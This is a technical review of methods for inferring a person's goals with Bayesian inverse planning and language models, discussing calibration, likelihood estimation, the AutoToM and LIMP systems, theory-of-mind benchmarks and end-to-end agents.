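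Calibration seems to depend on the type of training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one small model in different ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, kept the model's confidence well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and training on preferences made calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to another cause of poor calibration: most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for them reward confident guessing.

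All these studies measured confidence in answers to questions. A speaker model has to estimate the probability of a person's words given their plan, and good calibration on exams doesn't guarantee good estimates of this probability. But the studies give a reason to expect trouble from instruction-tuned models, because those models learn to talk as an assistant should, not as the person in the kitchen would.

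For example, suppose a tuned model puts 95% of its probability on one polite phrasing when the command is to hand over a red key, but only 30% on its most probable phrasing when the command is to unlock a red door. The person says, "Can you sort out the red one?" If this sentence gets the same share of the remaining probability in both cases, it is 70 / 5 = 14 times as probable under the door command. The sentence fits both commands equally well, so the entire difference comes from how much the model concentrates its probability on one phrasing of each command.

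### Whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

CLIPS applies Bayes' rule outside the language model. A simpler system could prompt the model with the evidence and have it output the goal, but that output may be inconsistent with the likelihoods the model assigns.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models with up to 14 billion parameters update their probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker likes reading social observers. The researchers measured the probability of each author before and after the evidence, and the probability of the evidence given each author. They then compared the change in the log odds with the change Bayes' rule required.

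The models usually shifted their answers in the right direction, and larger ones were more consistent. But for the ten models with published figures, the shift was only about 0.3 to 0.48 log units for each unit the likelihoods implied. In the earlier example, where the words favour goal A by four log units, such a model would shift towards A by only 1.2 to 1.9 units, or between 3 to 1 and 7 to 1. The actions favour B by 10 to 1, so the model would choose B where CLIPS would choose A.

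The test doesn't show which of them would be right. The model may be too cautious in using the evidence, or its likelihoods may be too extreme. The shortfall was largest where the evidence was a very improbable string, which could fit either explanation. Overly extreme likelihoods would be a problem for CLIPS, which uses such likelihoods as they are.

An advantage of applying Bayes' rule outside the language model is that multiplying likelihoods gives the same result in any order. In simulated court trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that language models' verdicts depended on the order of the evidence, even when the models were told to follow Bayes' rule. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of a conviction fell sharply.

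Newer models do better when the problem is explicit. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models tables of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no consequential errors when the cases had at most one feature. With five features, the Gemini and Claude models began to make some consequential errors. Part of the apparent error arose because the models assumed a different rule for how the features combine. These problems could be solved by counting, which is much easier than judging how likely someone is to say "the red one".

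### Getting access to the probabilities

CLIPS needs a language model's probability for a sentence the person said, and most of the newest commercial models don't readily provide it. Contributors to the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* report that none of the company's reasoning models, starting with o1-preview, has returned token probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting them from both models with reasoning off, but not when the output also had to follow a fixed format. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that they worked for GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, but that GPT-5.4-mini still caused problems. On Google's forum, a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* states that Gemini doesn't support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. These reports may be out of date, since providers can change access at any time.

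The probabilities in the OpenAI reports are also for text the model writes itself. In the GPT-5.4 example, the developer asked for the 20 most probable tokens at each position. A program could try to score the person's sentence one token at a time by looking up each token in that list. But a token outside the top 20 would have no score, and unusual words are most likely to be missing.

Reasoning creates a deeper difficulty. If a model writes a chain of reasoning r before it answers, the probability of an utterance is a sum over every chain it might have written:

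P(u | c) = Σ_r P(r | c) × P(u | c, r)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains end with "red" and 40% end with "blue". In a chain that ends with "red", that final token may have a probability near 1, although the overall probability of "red" is 0.6. Even with full access to the token probabilities, a developer would have to sample many chains to estimate the overall probability.

### Scores without token probabilities

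The easiest substitute is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared this with P(True), which shows the model a proposed answer and reads the probability it assigns to the token "true". Stated percentages were worse calibrated in all six instruction-tuned models in chat format. For Qwen3 30B, the calibration error was 0.68 for stated percentages and 0.19 for P(True). Earlier research had found stated confidence to be better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, so the result may depend on the models and the method.

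The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own, by an average of 18 points when they stated their confidence as a percentage. This matters for assistants that use the same model to propose goals and to score them. Presenting the goals as the user's suggestions would be an easy precaution.

Stated likelihoods can be too extreme to use. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a psychology experiment on belief updating, with language models as the participants. In 99.0% of GPT-4o's responses and 95.6% of Claude's, the model gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses, which made the likelihood ratio infinite. In an inverse planner, one such answer would permanently rule out a goal. A developer could set a minimum likelihood, but that minimum would then determine how much the words count as evidence.

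Another approach is to sample sentences from the model and count how often each one appears. Counting exact sentences is impractical, because a sentence with a log score of −12 would appear about once in 163,000 samples, and one with a score of −16 about once in nine million. A program could instead group sentences by meaning and count each group, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with answers. This needs far fewer samples but loses any information in the exact wording.

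The program could also show the model the sentence and count how often it proposes each goal. These frequencies estimate P(g | u), the probability of the goal given the words, but Bayes' rule uses P(u | g) as the likelihood. Suppose the model assigns tea four times the probability of soup before anyone speaks, and the person then says something that fits both equally well. Tea will make up about 80% of the samples. If an inverse planner with the same 4 to 1 prior uses those frequencies as a likelihood, its odds for tea rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, even though the words didn't favour tea. To avoid counting the prior twice, the program would have to divide each goal's frequency by the model's prior probability for that goal.

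Training can make sampling frequencies more reliable. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model for correct answers and for samples whose agreement with each other reflects whether they are correct. This training requires questions with known answers, but a person's unspoken goal is seldom known.

The third option, used by GOOD's 2025 version and BALI, is a judge model. Any model can be the judge, but its scores, like landmark scores, are not likelihoods. Winning 80% of comparisons could correspond to odds of 4 to 1 or 400 to 1, and in the flipped example that difference would determine which goal is inferred. Comparing every pair of goals is also slow, because 624 table settings make 194,376 pairs.

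### Adjusting the weight of the words

The simplest repair is to raise the likelihood of the words to a power, α:

P(g | u, actions) ∝ P(g) × P(u | g)^α × P(actions | g)

An α below 1 reduces the influence of the words, and an α above 1 increases it. In the flipped example, an α of 2 would restore the original answer with the flatter model. To choose α, researchers would record people talking and acting in pursuit of known goals, find the value that gives those goals the highest probability, and check it on held-out recordings. Fitting one number takes little data, but the data have to come from real speech. The utterances in the CLIPS problems are unsuitable because researchers wrote them.

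*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses such an exponent to predict world events. A language model rates how typical each new piece of evidence would be of each outcome, and the program applies Bayes' rule to the ratings. An exponent α below 1 stops overlapping evidence from counting too much. The paper reports results on the same sample used to choose α, so the exponent's benefit on new questions is uncertain. No one seems to have published a fitted exponent for language-guided inverse planning.

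A single exponent α can't correct every error, because a model that ranks the wrong goal first will still do so at any positive α. The right value may also differ between a terse speaker and a chatty one. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adjusts the calibration and the model together, using one objective to discourage overconfidence and another to preserve the model's ability to do its task.

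CLIPS could in principle learn α for each person, as it does with β for their actions, but it would have to rescale the probabilities for each exponent so that they still add up to 1 over everything the person could have said. Every likelihood is below 1, so a smaller exponent always makes it larger. Without rescaling, choosing the exponent that makes the words most probable would therefore push α toward 0, where words have no influence. Applying a temperature to each token does the rescaling, but it requires the probability of every possible next token.

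### Open-weight models

A developer who runs an open-weight model can get all of those probabilities for any text and keep a copy of the model, so no company can make the results impossible to reproduce. All six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested have base versions. The main requirement is hardware, but modest hardware can be enough, since curie had only 6.7 billion parameters and several current open models are about that size.

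*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) used open-weight Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters to score people's actions in inverse planning. The same access to the models would let researchers score utterances, which makes open-weight models the most practical replacement for curie and davinci-002. Showing that their probability ratios match how people talk would still require recorded speech.

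### Training models to imitate Bayesian inference

A more ambitious fix is to train the language model itself to update correctly. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which the user preferred. The user's preferences cover four features, such as price and number of stops, with five possible values each, so there are at most 5⁴ = 625 combinations. A program can check them all and compute the best recommendation in every round. Qiu and colleagues trained one model to imitate that program and another to predict the user's actual choice.

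Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested both models again in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on the user's choices. The original model was close to chance (33%). Training on the program's recommendations probably worked better because they are always the best guess available, while the user's choice in an early round can be impossible to predict from the evidence so far.

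The Bayesian model's uncertainty also matched the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30 for the other model. Uncertainty matters more for a speaker model than the top choice does. When the Bayesian model was wrong, it usually picked the program's second choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues could read estimates of the user's preferences from its middle layers, and transferring those estimates into the other model improved that model's recommendations, so the training had changed more than the final answers. But the Bayesian model's probabilities were still more extreme than the program's and would need adjusting before a planner could use them.

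Sun and colleagues found that training a model to report accurate probabilities didn't necessarily improve its decisions. This would matter less in CLIPS, where the planner makes the decisions and the language model only supplies the scores.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) compared Bayesian teachers with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, in two guessing games. Llama succeeded in only 0.2% of episodes in a game about a hidden circuit and 7.8% in one about films. Yet the models trained to imitate Llama had the lowest error in predicting their teacher, because Llama was so repetitive. Choosing a teacher by training error alone would therefore have meant choosing the worst one.

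In the flight task, the evidence was a series of choices between flights, with no speech to interpret and no plan to work out. To extend the method to a kitchen, researchers would need a program that computes the correct posterior from both actions and words. They could build one for small problems, where every goal can be listed, and hope that the trained language model generalises to larger ones. But the program would need its own speaker model, and the language model would learn to reproduce any mistakes in it.

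## Replacing the planner with a language model

Language models learn from so much text about people making tea that they can judge whether someone who wants tea is likely to fill a kettle, without planning the task. Several research groups have used this ability to take the planner out of inverse planning. They keep Bayes' rule, but a language model estimates how likely each action is under each goal:

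P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P_LM(a₁ | s₁, g) × P_LM(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

Here g is a goal, a₁ is the person's first action, s₁ is the situation in which they took it, and P_LM is the language model's probability estimate. These systems use the language model to evaluate the person's actions, whereas CLIPS uses it only to evaluate their words.

### What disappears with the planner

Replacing the planner with a language model makes most of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built by hand for CLIPS unnecessary. Without a search, the system needs no node budget or formula for counting missing forks. It doesn't need PDDL either, because a sentence such as "Mary walks to the fridge and opens it" is enough to describe an action. CLIPS may have to examine over a million nodes to score one step in the maze under one hypothesis, while a language model can score it in a single call.

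A planner computes an action's likelihood from how efficiently the action leads to the goal. A language model's estimate instead reflects what people tend to do in situations with similar descriptions, so an action it rates as likely may not lead towards the goal.

Suppose the yellow gem is behind a red door, and the only red key is behind a blue door. Someone who wants the gem has to fetch a blue key first. A planner finds this by searching, but a language model has to infer it while scoring the action. If it fails, it may treat the walk to the blue key as evidence that the yellow gem is not the goal.

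Small errors in these estimates can also build up over a long task, as they do when CLIPS misreads a habit.

### A trained substitute for the planner

An early system of this kind, BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models), appeared in 2024 together with a test called MMToM-QA. The test has 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things in an apartment, with about 36 actions per video. Half of its 600 questions are about the person's goals and half are about their beliefs. In one video, Mark looks in the stove and four kitchen cabinets, and is about to open the microwave. The question is whether he thinks there is a salmon in the microwave, assuming he wants one.

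BIP-ALM converts a video and its accompanying text into symbols, and uses hand-written rules to track where the person in the video might think each object is. A small language model, fine-tuned on simulated household behaviour, then scores the person's actions under each possible answer, and BIP-ALM chooses the answer with the highest total score.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, the June 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, passes what the small model has learned to a much larger one. They first train a small model to predict the actions in 1,000 simulated videos, then train it further to prefer effective actions to ineffective ones. They compare its probabilities with those of an untrained copy, and apply the same change to the large model:

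P(a) ∝ P_large(a) × P_trained(a) / P_untrained(a)

The table shows how this works, using invented probabilities for a person who wants milk.

| Action | Large model | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Open the cupboard | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Training doubled the small model's probability for the fridge and divided its probability for the cupboard by three. Applying the same changes to the large model's probabilities gives 0.60 and 0.23, which become 0.72 and 0.28 when rescaled to add up to 1. This avoids training the large model, whose 405 billion parameters would make training expensive.

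This method answered 81.3% of the MMToM-QA questions correctly, 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier system, while people scored 93.0%. Without the specialised training, using a larger model helped only a little. Llama 3.1 models scored 65.2% with 8 billion parameters, 66.6% with 70 billion and 69.4% with 405 billion.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the combined model can differ from a large model trained directly, if the small model's change approximates the effect of that training. The proof compares two language models, so it doesn't show that either predicts people correctly.

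In their paper, smaller language models became less accurate on VirtualHome planning tasks as the number of steps increased, and so did o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Only the 405-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy. A language model that scores actions may still need to plan, even without a separate planner.

### Adding words and hidden motives

BIP-ALM handles one person acting alone. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with two people, who may help each other, hinder each other or act independently. Its 900 questions cover 225 simulated household interactions, shown partly in video and partly in text. The questions ask what someone believes, whether they are trying to help, or what they think the other person wants.

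Their system, LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning), first combines the video and text into a written record of what each person did and said. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then turns each possible answer into a hypothesis H, made up of a person's belief, their social goal and their view of the other person's goal. LIMP scores the hypothesis using

P(H | actions, words) ∝ P(H) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | history, H) × ∏ₜ P(uₜ | history, H)

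where aₜ and uₜ are the person's actions and utterances, and the history includes what both people have done and said so far. GPT-4o estimates both kinds of likelihood. This is close to the formula in CLIPS, but there is no joint plan and no list of commands between the plan and the sentence.

Without the joint plan, LIMP can model the possibility that someone is lying. In one scene, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica directs him to a bedroom cabinet that doesn't contain one. The question states that she knows its contents. Suppose her words have a likelihood of 0.01 if she is trying to help, 0.30 if she is trying to hinder him and 0.02 if she is indifferent. With equal priors, the probability that she is trying to hinder him is 0.30 / 0.33, or 0.91. CLIPS would have to interpret the same words as an honest report of a shared plan.

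| Method | Correct answers on MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|
| People | 93.5% |
| LIMP | 76.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4% |
| LIMP without inverse planning | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% |
| BIP-ALM | 33.9% |

Each question has three possible answers, so BIP-ALM was no better than guessing. LIMP lost most of its advantage when Shi and colleagues removed the inverse planning. GPT-4o scored only 53.2% even when they gave it the true actions, so recognising the actions correctly wasn't enough. They attribute this to the models being much better at producing behaviour to fit a motive than at inferring the motive from behaviour. For example, GPT-4o could write a lie for someone who wanted to mislead Kevin more reliably than it could spot one. Inverse planning requires only the easier skill from the model and uses Bayes' rule to infer the motive.

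LIMP still did poorly on questions about social goals, answering 67.7% correctly, compared with 93.4% of the belief questions. It also depends on an accurate record of the video. If someone only opens and closes the fridge but the vision model records that they took something out, LIMP has to explain an action that never happened.

### Letting the language model choose what to infer

Both BIP-ALM and LIMP have a fixed set of things to infer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, a different team from the one that combined large and small models, made this choice part of the inference. Given a story and a question, AutoToM works as follows:

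1. A language model lists the relevant actions, utterances and situations in order.
2. It chooses the fewest hidden variables needed to answer the question, such as a person's goal or belief, and starts with only the latest time step.
3. It proposes a few possible values for each variable and drops those that fit badly.
4. It scores how well the remaining values fit together, and a program calculates the probability of each answer.
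5. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable or an earlier time step and tries again.

In one story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she thinks they are fresh. AutoToM first models only the state of the roses, what she observes and what she believes, and gives each answer a probability of 0.50. It then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal wouldn't use roses she believed were damaged, so the probability that she thinks they are fresh rises to 0.97.

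AutoToM can select from 30 structures at each time step, combining two ways to include behaviour, five ways to include beliefs and three ways to include goals. In CLIPS, researchers chose one structure in advance and used it throughout.

Zhang and colleagues ran AutoToM with GPT-4o on five tests and compared it with three reasoning models. ToMi and BigToM consist mainly of short stories about false beliefs, and Hi-ToM covers beliefs about other people's beliefs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

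| Test | AutoToM | o3-mini-high | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 88.3 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 89.4 | 77.0 |
| BigToM | 86.9 | 86.9 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| MMToM-QA | 83.0 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| MuMA-ToM | 81.4 | 70.0 | 82.6 | 63.4 | 63.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 72.5 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 56.5 | 50.0 |
| Average | 82.4 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that AutoToM outperforms even large reasoning models. It does on average, but on every test except MMToM-QA, at least one reasoning model equalled or beat it. Without MMToM-QA, AutoToM's average lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking shrinks from 8.3 points to 3.1. The reasoning models date from early 2025 or before, so the comparison is a poor guide to how AutoToM would do against current ones.

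MMToM-QA is the most relevant test here because half of its questions are about goals. AutoToM got 69.3% of these right, compared with 40.7% for o3-mini-high and 32.3% for GPT-4o alone. Each question offers two answers, so the other two models scored below chance and must have been making a systematic mistake. AutoToM corrected much of it, but still got almost a third of the goal questions wrong, while it got 96.7% of the belief questions right.

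### What AutoToM costs

AutoToM made an average of 27 model calls and used about 10,000 tokens per question. Choosing which time steps to consider saved a lot of computation on the long MMToM-QA videos.

| Time steps considered | Model calls per question | Correct answers on MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 7.7 | 76.5% |
| All | 101.3 | 76.2% |
| Chosen by AutoToM | 17.6 | 83.0% |

In the middle row, using the whole video was no better than using only the last step, and worse than letting AutoToM choose which steps to use. This is more worrying than the computation it required, because with accurate likelihoods, extra observations should improve inference on average, and irrelevant ones should make no difference. The likely reason is that the language model's errors accumulate over dozens of actions. AutoToM avoids some of these errors by ignoring most of the evidence, which is useful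 on a question-answering benchmark but riskier for a robot that needs to remember what someone did five minutes ago.

The scores may also miss some of the evidence in each action. At least one of AutoToM's prompts asks whether a statement is likely and allows only the answers A and B. Scoring actions this way rates how plausible each one is, but Bayes' rule requires probabilities that add up to 1 over everything the person could have done. Suppose someone picks up a plate. If they are setting a table, there may be ten equally sensible things to pick up first, so the plate has a probability of 0.1. If they are making a sandwich, the plate might have a probability of 0.5, so the action favours the sandwich by 5 to 1. But picking up a plate is plausible in both cases, so a model might rate both at 0.9, and the scores would then favour neither explanation.

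### Using AutoToM to help someone

Zhang and colleagues also tested AutoToM as a helper in a simulated household, where a person sets a table, prepares food, or puts things in the fridge or dishwasher. The helper knows these four kinds of task but has to infer which items the person wants, how many and where. The rules for generating the tasks allow about 600 goals, compared with twelve in the CLIPS household.

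When AutoToM guides a helper, it uses a particle filter to track the person's possible goals. At each step, the language model proposes enough goals to bring the total to 20, scores the person's latest action under each one, and drops any goal with a probability below 10%. A separate planner then chooses the helper's actions, so the language model replaces the planner only for interpreting the person's behaviour.

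| Method of inferring the goal | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8% |
| AutoToM | 27.7% |

A speed-up of 27.7% means a task taking 100 steps alone takes about 78 with help. GPT-4o was hardly better than a random guess on average, although its results were more consistent. The reasoning models took over a minute per step, which was too slow to test. The test had only 20 episodes, each run three times, but the large gap suggests that keeping weighted hypotheses helped.

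Unlike the Block Words program, the filter scores a new goal only on the latest action and doesn't correct for how likely the model was to propose it. The language model already uses that action to propose the goal, so the same evidence can count twice. A goal can therefore score well because of one recent action even if it poorly explains what came before.

AutoToM's household helper observes a person's actions but not their speech. Although AutoToM can interpret speech in its question-answering tests, the household results don't show whether a few words would make the helper more useful, as they did for CLIPS.

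### Building something with a person

The more recent *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a real robot. A person and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces in a space of 4 by 4 by 4 cells. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. The structure has to match both pictures, so the robot needs to infer what the person's picture shows.

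Mangalindan and colleagues considered a Boltzmann model of the person but noted that it might require solving a separate planning problem for every possible picture. They instead used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, to predict what the person might do for each picture. They then used a second prompt to compare those predictions with what the person did, and used the result as an approximate likelihood in Bayes' rule. The person and the robot can also talk, and what the person says can change the robot's beliefs and plans.

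The language model also plans the robot's actions. An ordinary program checks that each piece is available, fits in the space, doesn't overlap another piece and has support underneath. If an action fails, the language model tries again. This restores one guarantee that a planner would give for the robot's actions, but nothing similar checks the model's predictions about the person.

Five graduate students built structures with this robot, with a version that didn't infer their picture, and with one trained by reinforcement learning. They also rated their trust in each robot.

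| Robot | Average number of steps | Participants who finished | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

A test with five people is enough to show that the system can work outside a simulator, with real speech and real building pieces, and that something was badly wrong with the reinforcement-learning robot, since four of the five gave up in frustration. It can't show that inferring the goal saves time. The difference was 1.2 steps, and even if all five participants had been faster with goal inference, a result that lopsided would occur by chance one time in 16.

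The inference problem was also easy. The robot had four candidate pictures, each starting at a probability of 0.25, and the correct one was always among them. It updated its beliefs only twice per task. The average probability of the correct picture rose with each update, which is encouraging but gives little evidence of how well the method would work with a longer list.

The human participants probably account for some of the success. Two language-model agents building together in simulation finished only 6 of 10 structures within the 15-step limit, while people working with the language-model robots finished every time.

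### When the question contains the answer

Four of AutoToM's five tests are multiple-choice, and the published examples from BigToM also offer two answers, so whoever wrote the questions has already listed the possible goals. If the question is whether Mary wants crisps or an apple, AutoToM doesn't have to consider the hundreds of other things in her kitchen, because one of the two answers is guaranteed to be right.

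MuMA-ToM narrows the problem further. Many combinations of belief, motive and assumed goal could explain the same behaviour, so Shi and colleagues ask about one at a time and fix the other two. In Jessica's case, the question includes what she knows. They also ensure that one answer is clearly the most likely. These choices are sensible for a fair test, but a robot in the room with Jessica would have to infer all three at once.

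A language model can be much better at ranking given answers than at generating its own. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues on multiple-choice questions, a model that ranked the answers perfectly was right only a third of the time when it had to generate them. AutoToM generates possible values for the other hidden variables, but in these tests it still chooses its final answer from the given options.

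The household test avoids this problem because the language model proposes the goals itself. But its result is a speed-up, which even a partly correct goal can produce. A helper that brings two plates when the person wants one plate and one glass still saves them a trip. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the true goal was among the 20 particles, so the test doesn't show how well AutoToM solves the listing problem.

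### Rewarding confidence

AutoToM decides which variables and time steps to include by giving each model of the person, M, a score:

U(M) = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, the same measure of uncertainty that BALI uses to decide whether to ask a question. A confident answer scores higher than an uncertain one, and each extra variable adds a small penalty. AutoToM accepts a model when its score reaches −0.693, the score of a 50–50 split before the penalty. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, it can stop once the probability of one answer reaches about 67%.

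The score doesn't measure whether the model explains the person's behaviour. Suppose a model with two hidden variables assigns a probability of 0.90 to the wrong answer, and a model with three assigns 0.60 to the right one.

| Model of the person | Probability of the right answer | Entropy | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden variables | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.04 | −0.365 |
| Three hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.06 | −0.733 |

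AutoToM would choose the first model. Zhang and colleagues report a similar error that it made. Kofi, a chef, adds peanut butter to a soup, and an apprentice replaces the peanut butter with tomato paste. The story doesn't mention Kofi seeing the tomato paste, but AutoToM assumes that he did and concludes that he very probably believes it is in the soup. It corrects the answer only after a user points out the unsupported assumption.

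Adjusting the model until it is confident works fairly well on the published tests, where AutoToM's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.5% when it couldn't add variables. But most of these questions have one clearly correct answer, so a model that remains uncertain is usually missing something. An assistant often faces situations that are ambiguous. In the CLIPS maze problem with two red doors, the robot made the safer choice because it still treated two gems as possible. A program that kept adjusting its model until one gem was clearly the most likely could have opened the door that put the other out of reach.

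A more standard approach would be to prefer the model that makes the observed behaviour most probable:

P(behaviour | M) = Σ_v P(v | M) × P(behaviour | v, M)

where v covers the possible values of the hidden variables. If one model gives the behaviour a probability of 0.02 and another gives it 0.001, the first is 20 times better supported, even if it leaves the goal less certain. But this comparison needs true probabilities, so plausibility ratings wouldn't be enough. GPT-4o is also instruction-tuned, and such models tend to be overconfident, which makes low entropy an even less reliable sign of a correct answer.

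### Where the breadth comes from

These systems cover a much wider range of situations than any planner-based system has attempted. The same AutoToM program can reason about a florist, a chef and someone searching an apartment, without a PDDL description of any of them, and LIMP can account for the possibility that a speaker is lying.

Most of this breadth has come from dropping the planning. The number of possible goals in a kitchen still grows exponentially, but the systems consider only two to four supplied answers, or 20 generated by a language model. They also avoid planning long tasks, which is still hard, by relying on what the language model has learned about typical behaviour. This is reasonable for familiar activities, because someone who fills a kettle probably wants a hot drink, and comparing routes is unnecessary for inferring this. Human observers may infer goals in much the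 same way.

LIMP and AutoToM also provide evidence that the Bayesian layer is worth keeping, at least with the models they used. Both used GPT-4o for their estimates and did much better than GPT-4o alone. It is less clear whether current models would gain as much, since many now infer people's intentions without a Bayesian layer.

There has been no good test of what the planner contributed. Such a test would compare a planner and a language model as the actor model on the same problems, with the same hypotheses, as the tasks became longer. A rough comparison is possible on two older experiments with human judgments. In six of the 2009 mazes, AutoToM's probabilities correlated with people's at 0.93, close to the 0.97 that Baker and colleagues reported for their planner-based model on the full set. In the food-truck scenes, AutoToM reached 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, while LIRAS,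 which uses a planner, reached 0.75 and 0.80. But AutoToM received written captions for seven selected scenes, while LIRAS worked from animations of all 78, which AutoToM couldn't use.

These scenes are also simple enough that a good description nearly reveals the answer. A planner should matter more when an unfamiliar rule changes which actions make sense, as when reusable keys in the LIRAS maze made a different gem plausible. It may matter less when people follow habits that an efficient planner would misread, because a language model can learn from text that cooks often get out a chopping board before deciding what to chop. MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM can't test this second possibility because computer programs, not people, control all the characters whose actions the language models interpret.

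## How well end-to-end agents infer intent

AutoToM and LIMP still use Bayes' rule to compare possible goals. An end-to-end agent is a language model that chooses actions directly from instructions and observations, without Bayes' rule, a separate planner, or an explicit distribution over goals. Most AI agents that write software or operate computers work roughly this way, and people often give them vague requests.

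### From an unclear request to an action

Suppose someone in a maze with three red keys says, "Can you pass me the red key?" An end-to-end agent would receive the rules, a picture or description of the maze, a record of what everyone has done and said, and a list of actions it can take. It might then go through these steps:

1. It writes some reasoning, such as "They have been walking toward the yellow gem, and key 2 opens the door in front of it."
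2. It fetches key 2, or asks, "Do you mean the one by the blue door?"
3. The result of the action, or the person's answer, goes into the record.
4. It reads the longer record and chooses again.

If the person now says, "No, the other one," the agent, unlike CLIPS, can usually work out what "other" refers to because the original request and its own action are still in the record.

The agent relies on patterns from human text, which contains many examples of people making vague requests and others responding sensibly. Because the model can generate goals as needed, nobody has to list them in advance, such as the gems in a gridworld. Nor does anyone have to write PDDL or find a fast way to estimate costs. The text also describes many people making mistakes, such as cooks forgetting the salt, so the agent has some information about how people behave when they aren't efficient. The same model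 can work in a maze, a kitchen or a spreadsheet without any new code.

An agent that accepts corrections also doesn't have to be right the first time. Suppose it has a 70% chance of picking the right key, a wrong key wastes two steps, and asking a question takes one. Guessing then wastes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 steps on average, so it is better than asking. But keys in Doors, Keys & Gems disappear after one use. If the agent uses the wrong key on the wrong door, the gem may be permanently out of reach, even if the agent is then corrected.

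### No distribution to inspect

One way to write an assistant's choice of action is

P(a | h) = Σ_g P(g | h) × P(a | g, h)

where h is the history so far, g is a goal and a is an action. An inverse planner computes P(g | h) as a separate step. An end-to-end agent produces the action directly, and anyone watching sees only the left side.

Suppose an agent opens the left door in 70 runs out of 100. It may assign a 70% probability to the person wanting the gem behind that door, or it may be certain which gem they want but unsure of the best route. Asking the person which gem they want would help only in the first case, but the agent's behaviour is the same in both.

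The robot arm built by Fu and colleagues uses an explicit distribution over goals to decide when to help, and BALI uses one to decide when to ask. After a mistake, a developer can also check whether the true goal was missing from the list or had a low probability. An end-to-end agent might make equally good decisions, but it would be much harder for a developer to find out why it made a bad one.

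The agent's written explanations are only a partial substitute, because they don't always match its answers. Gusmão and colleagues saw this when they asked language models to score possible goals and then explain the scores. GPT-4o once wrote that no goal on the list mentioned a particular block when several did. In another case, it described a block as important but gave scores that didn't reflect that.

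Asking the agent for percentages would at least produce a distribution, but instruction-tuned models often state badly calibrated percentages, and the agent may not act on them.

### Grid games without instructions

GPT-4V scored close to chance on the CLIPS mazes in 2024, mostly because it misread the images. That result no longer reflects what language models can do in gridworlds.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based grid games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, how objects behave and what counts as winning. The *Results* table from ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the version behind OpenAI's score, reached 100% only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard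 setup.

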